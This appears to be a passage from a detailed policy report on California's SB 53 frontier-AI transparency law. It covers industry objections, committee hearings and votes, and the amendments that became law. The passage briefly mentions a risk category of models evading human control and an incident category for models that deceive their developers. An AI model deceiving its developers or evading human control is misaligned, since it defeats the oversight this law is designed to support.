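In its letter, Chamber of Progress objected to the standard of proof. It feared that companies would be investigated for what a model might enable, even if they had done no harm, and it singled out evasion of human control as too abstract to assess. But a law meant to give early warning has to deal with possible harm, and the bill called for companies to explain their assessments but did not prescribe the results. The letter also said the definition used the phrase "materially likely", which was not in the July 8 text.

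### Trade secrets and security

The July 8 text required a protocol to describe "in specific detail" how the company protected its unreleased model weights. CalChamber compared this to a bank posting online where its security cameras were, what routines its guards followed and when it emptied the vault. It cited the Working Group's advice that general information about risks can safely be public, but specific vulnerabilities call for more care. BSA, a software trade group, later repeated the point in a letter on the amended bill, warning of "a roadmap for bad actors".

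The bill already allowed redactions to protect trade secrets and security, which was a fairly strong safeguard. CalChamber wanted companies to be able to redact other confidential or proprietary information, which could have hidden much of what the bill was meant to reveal. Chamber of Progress argued that even describing the "character and justification" of a redaction might give secrets away, but the bill required that description only to the extent that the reason for the redaction allowed.

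These rules posed little risk to companies with real security concerns. The greater risk was that companies would redact too much, because the bill did not provide for routine review of redactions.

CalChamber also worried that detailed protocols would tie developers to outdated methods, even after they found a better safeguard than the one they had promised. The bill's text allowed a company to switch safeguards if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

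### Models that other companies modify

Developers often let others adapt their models, and some publish the weights for anyone to download. CalChamber argued that the original developer could not report incidents involving systems it did not control, and should not be held responsible for a model that someone else had altered. It also argued that the bill, unlike the Working Group report, did not recognise that several companies may be involved in developing and adapting a model.

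Parts of the bill did take account of how much control a developer had over its model. A developer had 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so it did not break the rule by failing to report incidents it didn't know about. The duty to describe how it would monitor and respond to incidents applied only to the extent that it controlled the model.

The bill did not specify when a modified model stopped being the original developer's. The amended definition of a large developer made this less clear because it counted the computing power used for the original training run together with that used for any later fine-tuning. This could be read as covering a high-revenue company that had made small changes to a very large model trained by someone else. CalChamber's request for a clear rule on modified models was among its easiest to justify, but neither the committee's amendments nor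 the hearing discussion provided one.

### The Attorney General's power over scope

The bill would let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. CalChamber objected to giving an office without technical expertise "unfettered or unchecked authority" over the law's reach. MultiState also thought the provision would give the Attorney General "a ton of power" over developers.

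However, a new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and the Attorney General had to consider international standards and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. CalChamber also criticised the restriction to the frontier because it kept the law from responding to evidence about small companies. CalChamber called this a tension within the bill, but its own position had the same tension, because it wanted the law to adapt quickly to new evidence but did not want an official to make the changes.

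CalChamber read one detail of the bill more accurately than the committee's staff did. Staff wrote at one point in their analysis that the Attorney General was required to update the definition, but the bill said only that the Attorney General "may" do so each year, so the office could have left it unchanged indefinitely. CalChamber argued that even a yearly review by a legislative committee would do more to keep the definition current, though it did not propose one. It suggested instead that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks for testing models.

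### The members' questions

Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had not voted for SB 1047, complained that members had gotten about a week to digest the rewrite. She thought the 53-page analysis was probably a record, and took its length as a sign of how much remained unsettled. Wiener replied that he had said early in the year that he was waiting for the Working Group, and had released an outline soon after its report came out. He added that Congress was doing nothing. Irwin supported the bill that day but urged him to spend the next two months working with the opposition and to make sure Newsom could accept the result.

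Irwin's point about the timing was reasonable. CalChamber described its letter as initial views, and Daylami said its members were still studying the committee's amendments, including the audit requirement that worried them most. The hearing gave the July 8 text much more scrutiny than the amendments the committee was about to approve.

Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair, also asked whether the state was rushing. She said the European Union had spent several years working through its rules with companies. She also worried that smaller firms could raise $1 billion and then do as they liked with AI. Wiener answered that the technology was moving quickly, that the issues were well understood and that he had been talking to companies of every size. His answer addressed consultation but not the gap in coverage, since the new revenue test would exempt a firm that raised $1 billion but earned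 little.

Alexandra Macedo, another Republican, said she would not vote that day but looked forward to supporting the bill on the Assembly floor once Wiener had worked on it further. She said she had backed it in the Judiciary Committee. Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025) dates that vote to 1 July, a week before the transparency rules were added, so her earlier support covered little of the current bill.

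Bauer-Kahan answered the industry most directly by pointing out that companies would write the safety protocols they then had to follow. This addresses the charge that legislators were dictating technical methods to engineers, but not the complaints about who was covered or how much they had to reveal, because the bill itself set both.

She had less basis for telling CalChamber's representatives that they had not opposed the whistleblower protections. Daylami had just explained that CalChamber took no position on the earlier bill, and CalChamber's letter criticised the protections at some length. The group wanted safeguards against abuse and objected to counting contractors as employees.

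### The vote

The committee approved the bill with no votes against it, but records differ on the number in favour. Bloomberg Law reported 9-0 that afternoon, and FastDemocracy's bill history gives the same count. The committee's own *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) lists ten members in favour, as does Open States, and the September analysis also gives 10-0.

According to the transcript, SB 53 had seven votes after the first roll call, and Bauer-Kahan kept the roll open for absent members. Staff then had to send the bill out of the committee before three o'clock. At the end of the hearing, she told members they could still add their names informally through the committee secretary, so the tenth vote was probably added this way.

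Nine Democrats and one Republican, Dixon, voted for the bill. Five members did not vote: Democrats Isaac Bryan and Buffy Wicks, and Republicans Carl DeMaio, Joe Patterson and Macedo. Bryan, Wicks, DeMaio and Patterson also have no recorded vote on the only other bill that left the committee early, so they probably missed the roll call and may have had no objection to SB 53. Macedo chose not to vote. When the bill returned in September, she cast the only vote against it, according to the committee's roll call that day.

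## Which of the committee's changes survived the September rehearing and became law?

The vote of 16 July sent SB 53 to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. On 29 August the committee approved the bill 11-1, but removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) lists both changes in one line, without reasons. The list uses the label "author's amendments" for changes that a bill's author requested. Another of Wiener's bills has that label and SB 53 does not, so the committee probably imposed both changes.

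The audits were probably not dropped to save the state money, since developers would have paid for them. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September text for the Assembly floor, reports that the California Department of Justice did expect the bill to cost it about $2 million a year, but this was for reviewing incident reports, investigations and enforcement.

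The rest of the changes came on the floor on September 5. At the September hearing, Wiener said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", meaning Newsom's, according to the CalMatters transcript. Because the Assembly had substantially amended the bill after the July hearing, it sent the bill back to the committee under Assembly Rule 77.2. The committee reheard it three days later and approved it unchanged. LegiScan records no later amendment, so the September 5 text is the law.

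| | July 17 text | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue test | Over $100 million | Over $500 million, including affiliates; lighter duties for other frontier developers |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models | Frontier models only, except in the whistleblower rules |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation from 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
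| Assessments of internal use | Published | Summaries go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | Include any theft of model weights, and a model's first crossing of a capability threshold | Include theft only if it results in death or bodily injury; crossing a threshold does not count |
| Ability to shut a model down | Developer must disclose whether it has this | No such disclosure |
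| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Civil penalties | Tiers with maximums from $10,000 to $10 million; right to cure a first minor violation | Up to $1 million per violation; no right to cure |

### Who is covered

The committee's revenue test had exempted smaller developers entirely. The September 5 text raised the revenue threshold but covered smaller developers again, with lighter duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is now a "frontier developer", and one with revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers have to publish a frontier AI framework, the new name for the safety and security protocol.

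A smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, follow most of the whistleblower rules and publish a short transparency report with each new model. The report must cover matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but none of the required items concerns catastrophic risk. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies its civil penalty only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would be breaking the law but would not face a fine under it.

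Large companies benefited from the change to which models the bill covers. In July, TechNet had complained that one very large model would bring all of a company's small, low-risk tools under the bill. The September 5 text applies only the whistleblower rules to those tools.

The new definitions also partly resolve the problem of modified models. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a company that makes small changes to someone else's model should not qualify. But the text still leaves unclear whether the original developer has duties for a model that another company has substantially altered. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote a joint letter asking for a clear exemption, which the committee reprinted in its September analysis.

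Replacing regulation by the Attorney General with advice from the Department of Technology met CalChamber's objection to unchecked authority, but it made the law slower to update. The department can recommend new tests, including ones based on what a model can do, but the legislature must pass a bill to adopt them. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

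### Catastrophic risk and capability thresholds

The committee lowered the number of victims required by the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50, and that change survived. Other parts of the definition became narrower. The harm must now come from a single incident, whereas the July 8 text also counted harm from a course of conduct. A model that stole small sums from millions of people over a year might therefore fall outside the definition, even if the total passed $1 billion.

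The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is much closer to the Working Group's idea of marginal risk than anything in the July texts.

The change on cyberattacks is harder to defend. The July texts covered a model that assisted in an attack. The enacted definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that disabled a power grid would apparently fall outside that definition if a criminal closely directed the model, no matter how many people died. Yet Wiener told the committee in September that the dangers he had in mind included models making it easier to shut down the electric grid.

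The committee's main addition to the disclosures, capability thresholds, became law in a weaker form. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. CalChamber and its allies welcomed a reduction in the detail required.

The transparency report for a new model must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results. It no longer has to state specifically whether the model reached a threshold, or give the developer's reasons for releasing it. An honest summary would often reveal that a model had crossed a threshold, but the wording gives the developer more choice about how to present this. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the first floor analysis of the September 5 text, therefore wrongly states that developers "must disclose when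 their models exceed these thresholds".

The shutdown disclosure disappeared with less notice. The floor analysis of the 2 September text still describes it, but it is not one of the ten subjects that the enacted law requires a framework to cover. John Bennett, who also prepared the committee's September analysis, listed thirteen sets of changes since July. He did not name this one, though he mentioned that the amendments simplified the disclosure requirements.

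### If someone steals a model

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a large company's frontier model. The company discovers the theft the next day, and nobody has been hurt. Under the July 17 text, this would have been a critical safety incident, and the company would have had 15 days to report it to the Attorney General.

Under the law as enacted, the company does not have to report the theft, because theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If the thief used the model six months later to injure someone, the company would have 15 days from discovering this to tell the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. But the company no longer controls the stolen copy and might never learn how the thief used it.

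The same change weakens the committee's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers, which otherwise survived almost intact. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a theft that has hurt nobody, even if the company has good reason to think the thief is planning an attack.

Bennett still gave the example of a company discovering that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. On a plain reading, a weapon that nobody has used may not qualify either, because the law requires "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Only the category covering models that deceive their developers requires no injury or other harm, though the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

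A narrower list might keep companies from sending the state many reports of minor intrusions, each containing sensitive information. But a stolen model can do damage long after the theft, and a warning is most useful to officials before that damage occurs. A rule limited to the theft of a complete set of weights would have kept the early warning without covering every intrusion.

An employee could still tell the Attorney General about the theft. The whistleblower rules protect an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities, which include storing a model, pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. But the company itself could lawfully keep the theft quiet, so the state would depend on an employee being willing to report it.

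### Confidential reports and whistleblowers

The July 17 text would have let the public read companies' assessments of the risks from models they used internally. Under the law, large frontier developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Companies must still explain in their public frameworks how they manage these risks, but the public does not see the results of the assessments.

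CalChamber and its allies objected even to this arrangement, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might try to steal them. The concern about theft is reasonable, since the office will hold information about powerful unreleased models.

The law kept the committee's yearly public summaries but split them between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services summarises incident reports, and the Attorney General summarises reports from whistleblowers. Both can also share individual reports with other officials, as the Attorney General could have done under the July 17 text.

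Contractors lost the protection they had in July. Bennett pointed out that this excludes auditors and red-teamers, the specialists companies hire to attack a model and find its weaknesses. This change and the loss of the audits removed much of what the bill had offered to people who examine a model from outside the company. Employees of frontier developers gained broader protection in one respect, because it also covers dangers from foundation models below the compute threshold.

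### One limit on penalties

Bennett described the new penalties as a reduction in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is correct for a company that knowingly and repeatedly creates a serious risk. The maximum rose for a company that makes a harmless mistake, because the September 5 text removed the $10,000 limit on the mildest violations. The text also removed the right to cure.

CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA objected that a company could be fined $1 million "for a possible paperwork error", and again asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. That amount is the maximum, and the law ties fines to the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose close to $1 million for a late document. But the trade groups were right that companies had lost a guarantee. A right to correct harmless errors within a short period would have done the state little harm.

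The new maximum fine of $1 million is low, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that can be fined under the act. Bennett contrasted it with the much higher penalties in New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's decision. He no longer presented audits as a difference between the two bills, but he still linked to the outdated version of the New York bill.

The trade groups also complained that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident. The law largely deals with this by requiring only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use in the first report, which the developer can amend later.

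The committee's ban on companies making false claims about following their own frameworks also survived. It now excludes good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### The hearing of 11 September

At the brief rehearing, Adam Billen, vice president of public policy at Encode, said AI seemed to be following the same path as unregulated social media. He said many companies had publicly committed to basic safety testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises. He also said the final text resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, and that it followed the Working Group's recommendations more closely. It does so on marginal risk and on the new duties for smaller developers, but not on outside assessment, which the Working Group had considered essential.

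Anthropic had by then become the first major frontier developer to support the bill. Its representative stated only the company's position at the hearing, but its letter gave its reasons. Anthropic preferred federal rules but thought the technology would advance before Congress agreed on them. It also favoured disclosure over what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its main argument was that, without a law, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

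Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the law would require it to change relatively little while binding competitors that might otherwise disclose less. The argument is still good, and it is a clearer reason for the law than the sponsors offered in July, when they stressed how little the bill added to existing practice.

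The opponents said little. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber thanked Wiener for his work and referred members to the joint letter, and representatives of TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress endorsed her remarks. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA kept their "oppose unless amended" positions. Bennett cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

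Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair, asked most of the questions. She wanted to know how legislators could be sure the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that a serious accident would provoke a reaction much harsher than a light law passed in advance. Dixon then asked whether people with bad intentions would obey the law at all, and said those with less than $500 million in revenue would be "under the radar". Wiener conceded that someone could always go rogue, and said the bill had to balance safety against the burden on startups.

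Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, added that whistleblowers could expose dangers that bad actors would never report themselves. This works only if the danger arises inside a frontier developer, because the act's new protections do not cover employees of companies that stay below the compute threshold, the kind Dixon seemed to have in mind.

Dixon also asked why the large platforms had not taken a position. Wiener said he could not speak for them. Joe Patterson, another Republican, asked how the law would reach companies outside California, and Wiener answered that it applied to anyone doing business in the state. The definition of a frontier developer does not mention doing business in California, so his answer depends on the general limits on how far state law reaches.

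The committee approved the bill 12-1, according to its roll call. Dixon voted for it, as she had in July. Macedo cast the only vote against it and did not speak. Patterson and Carl DeMaio did not vote.

### Signature and the first year

The full Assembly passed the bill 59-7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29-8 the next day. That was the full Senate's first vote on the transparency rules, and the margin was much narrower than in its 37-0 vote in May.

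Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He said the new law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In the same announcement, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". The Working Group's three leaders wrote that the law "moves us towards" their report's principles of transparency and "trust but verify".

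The law's first yearly reports are due in 2027. The duty to summarize incidents and whistleblower reports begins on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the Department of Technology's first recommendations on whom the law should cover. As of early December 2026, the state did not yet have to tell the public how many incidents developers had reported. The individual reports are exempt from the public records law.

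The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the floor analysis written after the rehearing, estimated that running the system could cost the Office of Emergency Services a few million dollars a year. The Attorney General's costs would depend largely on whether the office brought enforcement cases.

The act lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. Developers can then choose to follow that standard instead, but a developer that does so and fails to meet it violates the California act. The act also does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could override the committee's surviving provisions.
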